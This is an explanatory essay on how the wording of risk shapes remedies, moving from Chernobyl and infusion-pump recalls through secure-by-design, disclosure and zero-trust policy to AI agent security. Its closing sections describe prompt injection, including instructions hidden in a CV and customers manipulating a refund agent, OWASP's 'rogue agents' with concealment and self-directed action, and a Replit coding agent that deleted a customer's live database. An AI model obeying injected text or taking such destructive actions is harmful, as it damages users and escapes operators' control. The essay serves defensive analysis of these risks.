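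The IAEA reports that work to make RBMK reactors safer began immediately after the Chernobyl accident. Engineers put 80 to 90 extra neutron absorbers in each core and replaced the control rods with a design that left no water beneath the graphite. They cut the rods' full insertion time from 18 seconds to 12. They also added a system of 24 fast rods that could act in less than 2.5 seconds, tested it at two plants in 1987 and 1988, and then installed it in every operating RBMK. Other work, such as switching to more highly enriched fuel and upgrading the oldest plants, was still under way in the early 1990s.

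The redesign measurably changed the reactor's physics. Engineers compare a jump in the reaction with the *delayed neutron fraction*, the small share of neutrons that emerge late enough to give a control system time to act. If the jump is larger than this fraction, power can rise almost instantly. Before the accident, replacing all the water with steam could cause a jump of four to five times the fraction. The extra absorbers, together with a rule that kept more control rods in the core, cut that jump to about the size of the fraction, and the new fuel was meant to lower it further.

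These figures came from Soviet specialists, and INSAG repeatedly wrote that it had "been told" of the improvements. All three of the specialists' computer models predicted that the modified reactors would shut down quickly enough. But their estimates of the first power surge at Chernobyl ranged from 3.5 to about 80 times the starting level, and none of them fully reproduced the runaway.

The Soviet commission itself pointed out that these extensive modifications did not fit an official account in which only the staff were to blame. That account may have affected who went to prison and what the public believed, but it did not stop engineers from redesigning the reactor. They could do this work while still talking about human error. The *Los Angeles Times* described the changes as making the reactors less sensitive to the kinds of errors the Chernobyl staff had made, and the first lesson in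 INSAG-1 was that designers should make plants as invulnerable as possible to human error.

Evidence of a design flaw was not enough by itself to get it fixed either. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the problem with the control rods in 1983. The chief engineering organization told other plants that it would restrict how far staff could raise the rods, but never did, and the rods were replaced only after the Chernobyl disaster. INSAG blamed poor communication and a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production.

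INSAG coined the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident to describe the attitudes and practices that should prevail at a nuclear plant. By 1992 it was using the same term to criticize a wider group, which included Soviet designers and regulators as well as the plant's staff.

### One faulty keypad and two remedies

An infusion pump delivers a drug to a patient at a rate a nurse sets. In 2006 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the keypad on some Alaris pumps could register one press as two. A nurse who entered 4 milliliters per hour might set the pump to 44. FDA's *Safety Information about the Alaris Signature Edition Gold Infusion Pump Seizure* called this a design defect that could kill a patient.

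The FDA had the unsold pumps seized at the factory, about 1,300 of them, worth some $1.8 million, according to Medical Device Daily. Hospitals could keep using the pumps they already had. FDA's *Class 1 Recall* (2006) passed on the manufacturer's instructions for nurses to stand squarely in front of the keypad, count the beeps, compare the screen with the prescription, and have a colleague check the settings for the most dangerous drugs. Before leaving the room, nurses were also supposed to watch the drip to see whether it looked too fast or too slow.

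The description was the same for both groups of pumps, so it cannot explain the different remedies. The FDA said that removing every pump could leave some hospitals short of them. A regulator can hold back pumps in a warehouse at little risk to patients, but removing a pump from a bedside could endanger someone whose life depends on it.

The instructions were a stopgap, and the manufacturer promised a warning label and, when available, a permanent correction. FDAnews' *Cardinal Health, FDA Reach Agreement on Alaris SE Infusion Pumps* reports that a 2007 agreement required a plan for correcting the pumps in use. Progress was slow. DOTmed's *Cardinal Health 303, Inc. Signs Amended Consent Decree With FDA* reported that the company was still correcting its violations of FDA manufacturing rules when it later signed a broader agreement covering its other pumps.

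The problem was wider than one company. FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* counted 87 infusion pump recalls from 2005 to 2009 and linked many of the reported incidents to deficiencies in design and engineering, and some to user error. Even when a regulator attributes the fault to the machine, it may have to ask nurses to count beeps as a temporary safeguard. Similarly, a shop that discovers a fault in its refund agent could need staff to check every payment until the supplier delivers a better model.

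### System safety and "human error"

The engineer Nancy Leveson of MIT has developed the most detailed version of system safety, which treats safety as a problem of control. In any system, a controller gives instructions to a process and receives feedback on how it responds. The controller, which could be a person, a computer or a regulator, needs an accurate picture of the process to choose the right instruction. An accident can happen when that picture is wrong, even if every component works as designed.

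An analyst using Leveson's method considers how each instruction could be dangerous. A controller could fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it would cause harm, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too early or too late. The analyst then looks for the causes of each case and adds limits or feedback to prevent it. For example, the refund agent might issue a second payment for the same order because it has no access to the first payment's status. Having the payment system send the agent a confirmation could prevent this without a better model or more careful staff.

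Chernobyl also fits this description. Operating the reactor safely depended on how much spare control the rods still provided, but the staff had no convenient display of that figure. A computer about 50 meters from the control desk calculated it, which took 10 to 15 minutes each time. The staff also did not know how strongly the figure affected the reactor's response to steam. After the accident, engineers added a display of the figure to the control room.

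Researchers who reject the old habit of blaming workers still disagree about what should replace it. Erik Hollnagel contrasts "Safety-I", which concentrates on preventing things from going wrong, with "Safety-II", which studies how people adapt to changing conditions so that work usually goes right. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) argues that Hollnagel misdescribes what safety engineers have done and that Safety-II is flawed. Leveson's alternative is a systems approach called Safety-III. If Leveson is right about the history, the story that engineers blamed people until a new theory changed their minds comes partly from labels applied later.

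Read and colleagues trace the dispute over "human error" to a 1983 conference at which the researcher David Woods urged investigators to look behind such errors to the design of the system, and Hollnagel questioned whether human error existed as a distinct phenomenon. Common estimates still attribute 50% to 90% of accidents to human failure, depending on the industry. Read and colleagues want to abandon this way of counting, because accidents in complex systems result from interactions between components and cannot be attributed to just one.

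The best-known figure of this kind is that 94% of serious US road crashes are due to human error. It comes from federal data that attribute the "critical reason" for these crashes to the driver. The critical reason is the last event in the chain that led to the crash, so a bad road or a confusing dashboard could also have contributed earlier. Read and colleagues observe that people use such figures to justify both stricter rules for humans and replacing humans with automation.

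Dropping the term altogether would also have a drawback. Fitts and Jones began by collecting hundreds of errors, and the pattern in those errors led them to examine the controls. Investigators who refused to record who pressed what would have less evidence. The harm comes when an investigation stops at the error, for example if a company closes a case after writing "staff failed to check the refund".

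Cockpits, cars and reactors became safer over decades without people having to stop talking about human error. Read and colleagues searched academic journals and found that use of the term began in the mid-to-late 1960s and has grown since, most sharply outside the specialist journals.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Blaming front-line workers in factories and cockpits usually led to training, warnings or punishment. These remedies are weak because they depend on people being careful every time, whereas a machine guard protects workers whether or not they are alert.

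Operator controls for AI can be solid engineering, so the lesson from industrial safety is not a reason to always favor changing the model. The resemblance between "operator control" and "operator error" can make these controls seem weaker than they are. If payment software blocks any refund above $100, the limit holds whether or not the shop's staff are paying attention. Having an employee approve every refund relies much more on that person's attention.

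The comparison also depends on whether the model is likened to the worker or to the machine, so supporters of model training and supporters of external controls could cite the same history. If the refund agent is like a worker, training the model to resist manipulation resembles retraining the worker, and a payment limit resembles a machine guard. If the agent is like a machine, training the model resembles a redesign by the manufacturer, and telling the shop to supervise it more closely resembles a warning label.

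A developer can also retrain every copy of a model at once and test the result on thousands of conversations, which no factory could do with its workers. But a model that scores well may still fail to recognize a new trick.

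## What followed changes of terms in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is a closer comparison for AI than factories or cockpits, because a software company can change every copy of a product at once, much as an AI developer can retrain a model, and because its attackers keep looking for new tricks. The field's vocabulary has changed repeatedly. People who once blamed careless users now ask for software that is "secure by design". Researchers who report flaws to software companies now call the practice "coordinated" rather than "responsible" disclosure. Network engineers who used to defend a perimeter now talk about "zero trust".

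### Passwords and the careless user

In the 1990s many security departments saw employees as the weak point in their defenses. Anne Adams and Angela Sasse, of University College London, questioned that view in *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), which drew on 139 questionnaires and 30 interviews. Half of the questionnaire respondents wrote their passwords down. Many had several passwords that changed often, and couldn't remember them all. Adams and Sasse concluded that the rules caused much of the carelessness and recommended giving people fewer passwords to remember.

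The rules lasted a long time after that. In 2010, researchers at the University of North Carolina studied expired passwords from more than 7,700 accounts. For 41% of the passwords, anyone who knew the old one could work out its replacement within seconds, so forcing people to change passwords gave little protection. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, advised against routine changes in 2017 and prohibited them in a 2025 revision. The new description of the user came well before the new rule, but the 2010 study also came before it, so the description can't fully explain the change.

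### A phrase from 2002

Microsoft was already using the term "secure by design" in 2002. Worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, had spread through its products the year before, and Bill Gates had told staff to put security ahead of new features. The company paused work on Windows to train about 8,500 people, and in 2004 it released an update that turned on the Windows firewall by default. The worms had given Microsoft a strong reason to make these changes, whatever term it used.

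Ten government agencies, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), took up the phrase in April 2023. In CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), they objected that manufacturers sell flawed products and then expect customers to install the fixes at their own expense. They called a product secure by design if its maker treats customers' security as a goal before development starts, and secure by default if it is safe to use as delivered, with no extra charge for security features.

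The measures the agencies recommend match this description. They advise manufacturers to use programming languages that prevent memory errors, and to write database queries so that an attacker's text can't run as a command (an attack called SQL injection). Each measure removes a whole class of flaw, including flaws nobody has found yet. But the same agencies chose the description and the measures together, so the match doesn't show that one led to the other.

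CISA compared the campaign to the car-safety campaign that followed Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, when Americans learned that crashes were not just "user errors". The comparison leaves out how much the car-safety campaign depended on federal standards and state seat-belt laws. CISA had no power to set such rules for software companies, so it asked them for voluntary commitments.

### What companies did after signing

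Companies that sign CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* promise to work in good faith toward seven goals over one year. These include wider use of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), fewer default passwords shared by every copy of a product, and logs that help customers discover break-ins. Sixty-eight companies signed on May 8, 2024, and the total later grew to hundreds. CISA does not enforce the pledge or verify what companies report.

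Six months later, five signatories described their progress in The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge*. They had done some of the work before signing. Amazon's cloud division considered itself "well aligned" with the goals when it signed, Fortinet had already eliminated default passwords, and Sophos already required multi-factor authentication for all users.

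Some of the newer measures were also under way before the pledge. Amazon announced in October 2023 that it would require multi-factor authentication for administrator accounts, and it began doing so in July 2024. The announcement had "Secure by Design" in its title, so the phrase may have had some influence even if the pledge had none. Microsoft promised customers more log data in 2023, after a breach of US officials' email. The State Department had discovered the breach using logs for which Microsoft charged extra.

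Other changes are easier to connect with the pledge. After signing, Fortinet switched on automatic updates for its entry-level devices and reported that customers installed more security fixes as a result. Okta, which sells login software, found exceptions in its default settings while preparing its commitment. It reported that 91% of administrators used multi-factor authentication and set a target of 100%.

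Even these changes may owe more to the pledge itself than to the phrase. The pledge gave companies a list of tasks, a deadline and some publicity, any of which could have prompted them to act even if it had been called something else. The companies also chose to sign, so they were probably already more interested in security than their competitors. The pressure was mild, though. A CISA adviser told The Record that the agency would not remove companies that fell behind.

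Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) describes CISA's review of the flaws that attackers exploited in fiscal years 2024 and 2025. The same avoidable coding errors recurred. In 2007 MITRE, a nonprofit that helps catalogue software flaws, called some mistakes "unforgivable" because they were well known and trivial to exploit. Three of today's ten most common types of flaw would have met that standard.

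Help Net Security concludes that years of voluntary pledges have underdelivered. The review can't rule out a modest effect, because the period it covers began before the 2024 pledge and attackers also exploit old products that predate better design practices. Counting published flaws wouldn't show whether the pledges worked either. CISA warns that a company may report more flaws at first because it is looking harder for them. The work required is a more obvious obstacle than vocabulary, since getting rid of memory errors can mean spending years rewriting a large program in another language.

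### Washington drops a mandate and keeps the phrase

The US government briefly required companies that sold it software to attest that they followed secure development practices. In 2020, attackers had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds, a program for managing networks, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* traces the attestation form to that attack and to smaller ones. The requirement dates from 2022, before CISA's guidance, so the guidance cannot have caused it.

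In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the requirement. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs, and may still use the form or ask suppliers for a list of the components in their software. The budget office still expects manufacturers to make secure products.

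Two months later President Trump's new cyber strategy moved away from another part of the earlier policy. The 2023 national strategy had sought to shift legal liability toward the developers of insecure software, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). That plan might have changed what companies built even if they signed no pledge, since a company facing lawsuits over a flaw has a financial reason to prevent it.

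The phrase "Secure by Design" has outlasted these policies. The two officials who led the campaign resigned in April 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Multiple top CISA officials behind ‘Secure by Design’ resign*, while the acting director said CISA remained committed to the principles. CISA was still promoting the phrase that December in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). The two former officials have since started their own software safety organization, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (2026). A federal supplier in late 2026 hears much the same language as in 2024 but no longer has a government-wide form to sign. If suppliers now cut back on secure development, that would suggest the form mattered more than the phrase.

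### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union put similar ideas into law. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers software and internet-connected devices, from phone apps to appliances, and one of its aims is to enforce secure-by-design principles, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The European Commission proposed the law in September 2022, seven months before CISA published its guidance, so the American campaign did not inspire the European law. CISA's guidance cites the law with approval.

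Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the flaw, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. They must also report severe security incidents on the same timetable, except that the final report is due within a month. The duty also covers products already on sale when it took effect.

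Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) point out in *Get Ready* that the reporting rules don't strictly require a company to fix the flaws it reports, although a company that has told regulators and customers about a flaw will feel pressure to fix it. The duty to address flaws through security updates starts on December 11, 2027, along with the design requirements for new products.

Companies that break the main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Fines of that size are enough to explain why a manufacturer would comply, regardless of the phrase. The phrase may have mattered earlier, by encouraging legislators to put the duties on manufacturers rather than their customers. But legislators also had a practical reason, since customers usually can't repair a product's code.

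### "Responsible" disclosure becomes "coordinated"

Someone who finds a flaw in a company's software can report it privately, publish it at once, or report it and publish after a deadline. Private reporting gives the company time to prepare a fix before criminals learn about the flaw. Publication pressures a company that would otherwise do nothing.

In the 2000s, software companies and many researchers called the private reporting of flaws "responsible disclosure". The term implied that a researcher who published early was irresponsible, but it implied no criticism of a company that left a flaw unfixed for a year. The argument over disclosure intensified in June 2010, when a Google engineer, Tavis Ormandy, published a flaw in Windows five days after reporting it to Microsoft. Google's security team replied to the critics in July with a post, "Rebooting Responsible Disclosure", which argued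 that companies had responsibilities too and suggested 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing a serious flaw. Two days later, Microsoft announced that it would replace "responsible" with "coordinated", but it did not adopt a fixed deadline.

Of the two companies, only the one that kept the old adjective wanted a deadline. Elsewhere, deadlines changed for other reasons or did not change at all. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps finders and companies deal with each other, adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000 and kept it after the new term arrived. In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, and gave companies 90 days to fix each flaw the team found. By Google's count, companies took an average of 52 days to fix these flaws in 2021, down from about 80 days in 2018. "Coordinated" was in use throughout that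 period, so the new word doesn't explain the improvement.

There is better evidence for the effect of publishing flaws. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that once a flaw was public, the chance that the company would release a fix at any given moment rose to nearly two and a half times its earlier level. Publication could put this pressure on a company regardless of which term the finder used.

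Finders did gain some legal protection under the new term. Companies that sign CISA's pledge promise to publish a policy that lets the public test their products, gives them a clear way to report flaws, and rules out legal action against those who follow it in good faith. The pledge calls coordinated disclosure a "mutually beneficial norm". A company's lawyers may find it easier to accept a policy that doesn't start by dividing people into responsible and irresponsible ones, although nobody seems to have tested this. Governments use the newer term too. In July 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency, and partners from Japan, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands published guidance on setting up coordinated disclosure programs (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*).

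For companies, the largest change in duties came from the Cyber Resilience Act, sixteen years after Microsoft replaced "responsible" with "coordinated" in its term for disclosure. Werry and colleagues describe disclosure before the act as mainly voluntary. From December 2027, the act will require manufacturers to have a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The term will then be part of a legal duty, and manufacturers will need a policy even if they have never considered the earlier argument over wording.

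### Zero trust

In a traditional company network, a firewall separates internal computers from the internet, and employees working from home connect through an encrypted link called a virtual private network (VPN). Computers inside the network can often reach many systems without further checks, so an attacker who steals one password may be able to move from machine to machine.

In 2010 John Kindervag, an analyst at the research company Forrester, proposed "zero trust" as an alternative to trusting traffic just because it came from inside a company's network. He compared the usual network to a sweet with a hard shell and a soft center. Security specialists had been making a similar argument since 2004 under the name "de-perimeterization".

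NIST turned the idea into a technical standard in August 2020. Under its design, every request for a file or an application goes through a checkpoint and gets the same checks whether it comes from headquarters or a hotel. A policy engine decides whether to approve the request based on the user, their device, the sensitivity of the resource, and anything unusual about the request. Approval gives the user access to that one resource for that one session, which the system can end if conditions change.

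For the refund agent, this would mean that the payment service checks the agent's identity and permissions even though both run on the shop's own computers. A hijacked stock-counting program on the same network could not issue refunds. But a customer could still talk the agent into a bad refund that it had permission to send, so the shop would also need a payment limit.

#### Breaches, orders and money

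Google began building such a system after Chinese hackers broke into its network in 2009. It called the project BeyondCorp and gave staff access based on their identity and device, wherever they connected from. The break-in came before Kindervag's report, so it is a more likely cause of the project than the new term.

The US government knew the term "zero trust" for years without doing much about it. In 2015 it discovered that hackers had stolen the personal records of 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, and a congressional committee recommended zero trust the following year. The first government-wide order came in May 2021, five months after the SolarWinds attack was discovered, when President Biden gave agencies 60 days to draw up plans for a zero trust architecture. A 2022 memo added specific targets for September 2024, such as login methods that resist phishing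 and encryption of web traffic inside agency networks.

In September 2021, a federal technology fund also awarded almost $60 million to zero trust projects at three agencies. Because a major breach, a presidential order and new funding all came within a year of each other, it is hard to tell how much the name contributed to the spread of zero trust after 2020. The 2010 report and the 2016 recommendation are better evidence of the name's effect because they came when the name was available but before the order and the funding.

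The same 2021 order required the government to demand secure development from its software suppliers. The government thus responded to the SolarWinds attack with measures aimed at both the company's product and the government's own open networks, without having to choose which to blame.

The term "zero trust" has outlasted the administration that ordered its adoption. Axios' *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term* (2026) lists it among the priorities for modernizing federal systems, so both parties have now endorsed it.

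### Telling a new architecture from a new label

As the 2024 deadline arrived, the federal chief information officer reported that the 24 largest agencies had reached the high 90 percent range on the zero trust targets. That suggests real work, since an agency can't give staff a phishing-resistant login without buying and installing something. But the figure measures progress on a list of tasks, and an agency could complete most of them while still letting old internal systems trust each other.

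A 2022 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, shows how other work can be labeled zero trust. The Secret Service had set four milestones for zero trust: assessing its systems, using cloud services, improving its logs, and moving to a newer version of the internet's addressing system. The White House had long required the newer addressing system for public-facing services, and the Secret Service had not met that requirement. All four milestones may be useful preparation, but none of them by itself makes a network check each request.

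Sellers have a reason to relabel too. NIST describes zero trust as a set of principles, not a single product, so a company can't get it just by making a purchase. But a seller can rename its VPN "zero trust access" without changing how it works. To check for a real change, the buyer could connect an unapproved laptop to the office network and see whether it reaches anything. It could disable an employee's account during a session and time how long the access lasts. It could also log in as a junior employee and compare the number of systems within reach with the number before the purchase. If an old VPN still gives broad access alongside the new product, the company's architecture hasn't changed.

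A network that passes these tests could still be breached. NIST warns that attackers may steal valid credentials or take over the policy engine. A malicious update from a trusted supplier could also get in, as one did in the SolarWinds attack, though tighter permissions should limit how far the attacker could go from there.

### Security metaphors and protective behavior

Computer security borrows much of its language, such as "virus" from medicine, "firewall" from building, and "Trojan horse" from a story about war. Josephine Wolff, a scholar of cybersecurity policy, argued in *Cybersecurity as Metaphor* (2014) that such terms shape how the public sees security incidents and how policymakers respond. A disease suggests hygiene and quarantine, a burglary suggests locks and police, and a war suggests retaliation. As with the crime metaphors that Thibodeau and Boroditsky tested, it is easier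 to show that a metaphor suggests a remedy than that anyone chose the remedy because of it.

Rick Wash looked more closely at behavior in *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (2010), which drew on interviews with 33 computer users. Some of them thought hackers were criminals who pursued only rich or important targets, and saw little need to protect themselves. Their precautions were consistent with their beliefs, but people may also adopt a belief that excuses them from precautions they find tedious.

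*A Brick Wall, a Locked Door, and a Bandit* (Raja, Hawkey and colleagues, 2011) compared a personal firewall's ordinary text warnings with warnings redesigned around a physical security metaphor. People understood the new warnings better and were more likely to make the safer choice. However, the new warnings also replaced text with pictures, so the metaphor may not explain all of the improvement.

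In *Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior?*, Brase, Vasserman and Hsu (2017) tested the effects of metaphor and number format separately. In two experiments, participants received the same kind of statistical problem about a threat, described in terms of cybersecurity, disease, physical security or crime. The numbers appeared either as percentages or as counts, such as 10 people out of 100. Participants then rated how likely they would be to act. The metaphors had some effect on the answers, including these ratings, but it was small compared with the effect of number format. No metaphor consistently helped people reason better than the plain cybersecurity description. The researchers recommended improving the content of security warnings instead of trying to change the metaphors people think with.

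## Engineering guidance for AI systems

Many engineers thought of prompt injection as a new form of SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) asked them to drop the comparison because of the fixes it suggested. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, called the comparison dangerous and offered a different one.

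### From SQL injection to the "inherently confusable deputy"

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text. If a recruiter asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job, and the candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV, the model may follow that instruction. The refund agent has the same weakness because it reads the customer's message alongside the shop's instructions.

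SQL injection looks similar because an attacker's text runs as a database command. But engineers can fix the underlying fault because databases handle commands and data differently. In a *parameterized query*, the programmer keeps a visitor's text separate from the command, so the database never runs that text, whatever it contains.

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. An engineer who expects a complete fix might buy a product that promises one and give the system more power than is safe.

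David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a *confused deputy* is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Unlike an ordinary confused deputy, which engineers can repair, a language model will remain confusable after every fix, so David C wants engineers to ask how much damage a fooled model could do. If an organization can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

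The two descriptions lead to different priorities. People who hope to separate instructions from data work on detecting injection attempts, training models to put real instructions first, and marking which part of the text is data. For a confusable deputy, David C gives priority to ordinary software limits on what the system can do, whatever the model writes. The post also recommends teaching developers and managers that some risk will remain, and logging what the model reads, writes and does. Failed tool calls are worth monitoring because an attacker will probably need several attempts. The post still recommends marking the data to make attacks harder, so the new name changes the priority of the measures more than the measures themselves.

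The limits can make an agent much less useful. Under one rule that David C quotes, when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A shop's customers can ask for refunds but can't approve them, so an agent that had read a customer's message could only file a request. Payment software with fixed rules, or an employee, would then have to approve it. The shop would lose much of the judgment about exceptions that it wanted from the agent. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

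### What changed after the NCSC post

Some of the measures existed before the new name. Earlier in 2025, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published what David C describes as one of the first major papers on limiting prompt injection through design. Engineers could already find such designs while many of their colleagues were still comparing prompt injection to SQL injection.

The NCSC has since repeated the advice in guidance on AI agents. It tells organizations to give an agent the least access it needs for the shortest time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. An agent whose actions an organization cannot understand, monitor or contain "is not ready for deployment".

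It is unclear whether any company changed a product because of the post. A company that narrowed its agent's permissions in 2026 could have been responding to the NCSC, to a customer's demand or to one of that year's incidents. Good evidence would be a design record showing that engineers planned to rely on detection, then read the argument and cut the agent's permissions instead.

Even a record like that would not isolate the effect of wording, because the two names have different technical implications. The comparison with SQL injection implies that a complete fix exists, while "inherently confusable" implies that it doesn't. An engineer who becomes convinced that no complete fix exists should change plans whatever anyone calls the problem. The case is more like the experiment on accident reports, whose readers received different facts, than the one that swapped "beast" for "virus". In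 a fair test, researchers would explain to all the engineers how models process text, then give half of them one name and half the other.

SQL injection also shows that describing a vulnerability accurately may not be enough to get it fixed. Researchers first described the attack in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, when few database-backed websites had protections against it. David C writes that it took a decade of break-ins and leaks to improve default settings.

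### "Excessive agency" and "rogue agents"

The names in OWASP's lists of software weaknesses place the risk from agents in different parts of the system. "Excessive agency", in its top ten for applications built on language models, refers to what an organization has allowed an agent to do. The 2025 edition traced it to tools with more functions than the job needs, permissions that are too broad, and too much freedom to act without approval. An organization working from this definition would remove the extra functions, narrow the permissions, and have a person approve important actions.

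OWASP's separate top ten for agents (2025) ends with "rogue agents". According to a summary by the security company Aikido, the recommended measures are governance, sandboxing (running the agent in a sealed-off environment), monitoring of the agent's behavior, and kill switches. All of them work from outside the model, even though OWASP associates the entry with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", which sounds like a problem inside the model. The name alone would suggest retraining the model or testing its honesty. The measures also suit an agent that an attacker has taken over, which the entry covers too.

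OWASP's example of "rogue agents" is the "Replit meltdown", in which a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database in July 2025. Replit responded with an operator control, separating the databases its agent uses for development from live ones.

The intended readers probably explain this better than the name does. OWASP writes largely for people who build and protect applications, and most of them cannot retrain the model they rent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, divides the work in the same way. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) asks developers to keep improving their models' defenses against prompt injection and against false information planted in an agent's memory, and assigns sandboxing, limited access, monitoring and logging to deployers.

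"Excessive agency" has risen in OWASP's rankings under the same name. It ranked eighth in the first list in 2023 and rose from sixth to third in 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. Practitioners thought the threat had grown considerably. Agents had gained more tools and permissions in those years, so changes in the systems explain the rise better than changes in vocabulary.

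OWASP (2026) quotes Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, who says that expert judgment and incident data agree most clearly on this risk. He says "the work is to contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts". The NCSC makes a similar argument, but Zenity sponsors the OWASP project and sells security for agents, so it also has a commercial reason to describe the problem as one of containment.

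Citadelo, a security testing company, draws similar advice from the whole 2026 list. It recommends hard spending caps, automatic cut-offs for agents stuck in loops, and avoiding tools that can run arbitrary code. Prompt injection is still first on that list, so a risk named for the model's input can also lead to a spending cap.

### Control overlays

The US standards institute, NIST, instead describes AI risks in terms that security departments already use. It maintains a catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy controls, which federal agencies must draw on to protect their systems. In August 2025 it proposed *control overlays* for AI. An overlay selects the controls that matter most for one kind of system and adds instructions for applying them.

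NIST proposed overlays for five situations: using a generative AI assistant, using predictive AI, running a single agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. Each would adapt controls that auditors already know. One of the oldest is "least privilege", which limits an account to the access it needs. In the refund case, an overlay could treat the agent as an account holder and the payment tool as part of its access. It could also apply the event-logging control to every refund the agent attempts.

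An auditor could check both without knowing why a model complies with a manipulative customer. Agencies also organize staff, budgets and inspections around these controls, so the translation helps settle which department does the work. But in an agency that already limits every software account, an overlay might add paperwork and change little else.

The approach misses risks that don't match an existing control. The catalogue can easily accommodate a limit on refunds, but not an agent's tendency to give in to repeated pleading. The overlay for developers could address some of these tendencies through testing. But NIST still emphasizes protecting information and systems, and an agent can harm a customer with bad advice even when every access control works as intended.

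### Counting the recommended measures

If people mostly described AI risk as a property of the model, and those descriptions determined the remedies, published guidance would consist largely of changes to models. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough check. It extracts 831 measures from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025 by governments, standards bodies and researchers, and sorts them into 23 subcategories. Its main headings don't separate the model from its surroundings, but the subcategories can be regrouped to do so, as follows.

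| Where the measure acts | Subcategories included | Measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Alignment; model safety engineering | 47 | 6% |
| The surrounding system | Security of models and infrastructure; content controls; access; staged release; monitoring; incident response | 165 | 20% |
| The organization | All governance and transparency measures | 419 | 50% |
| More than one of these | Testing and auditing; data governance | 184 | 22% |
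| Unclassified | Broad aims such as "safety culture" | 16 | 2% |

Half of the 831 measures are organizational, such as risk management procedures, board oversight and published reports. Only nine are about alignment. These counts suggest that, at least in written guidance, attention to the model does not crowd out everything else.

The comparison between work on the model and work on the surrounding system is much less certain. Testing can mean probing a model before release or auditing a company's procedures, and data governance covers both training data and users' privacy. If all 184 testing and data governance measures counted as work on the model, the model's share would be 28%, ahead of the surrounding system's 20%. "Model safety engineering" could also include safeguards that constrain a model without changing its weights.

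The number of measures also doesn't indicate how much effort they take. A document can list ten reporting duties and a single training method that takes more work than all ten combined. Two documents, from NIST and the UK government, supply 45% of the measures. Saeri and colleagues caution that a frequently mentioned measure isn't necessarily important or widely adopted.

The NCSC's advice centers on restricting an agent's tools and permissions, but none of the 23 subcategories is specifically about this. "Access management" covers who may use an AI system and for what purpose. The choice of documents may explain the gap, since most of them concern the developers of the most capable models more than the companies that buy from them.

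The survey also shows that a shared term doesn't guarantee agreement about what it means. All 13 documents recommend "risk management", but some stress rules and culture while others stress monitoring a system in use, so two companies could both promise risk management and build quite different things. In an earlier survey of AI experts that Saeri and colleagues cite, 26% answered "I don't know" about "enterprise risk management", more than for any other practice.

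The same material allows a more direct test, because seven of the 13 documents explicitly link measures to risks. One pairs the risk of an AI pursuing its own goals with a system for validating alignment. Researchers could sort the risks in these seven documents by whether they are described as problems with the model or with its use, and compare the measures linked to each group. This would show whether the measures differ with the descriptions, but not which the writers chose first.

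### Developers' safety frameworks

Large AI developers can choose between the two kinds of measure more freely than a shop can, and they set out many of those choices in their safety frameworks. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026, *International AI Safety Report*).

These frameworks usually start from what a model can do. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses severe risks from the "high-impact capabilities" of models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets capability thresholds and commits the company not to deploy a model that crosses one until it has built sufficient safeguards. Singhal criticizes this approach, arguing that such documents blame the model alone.

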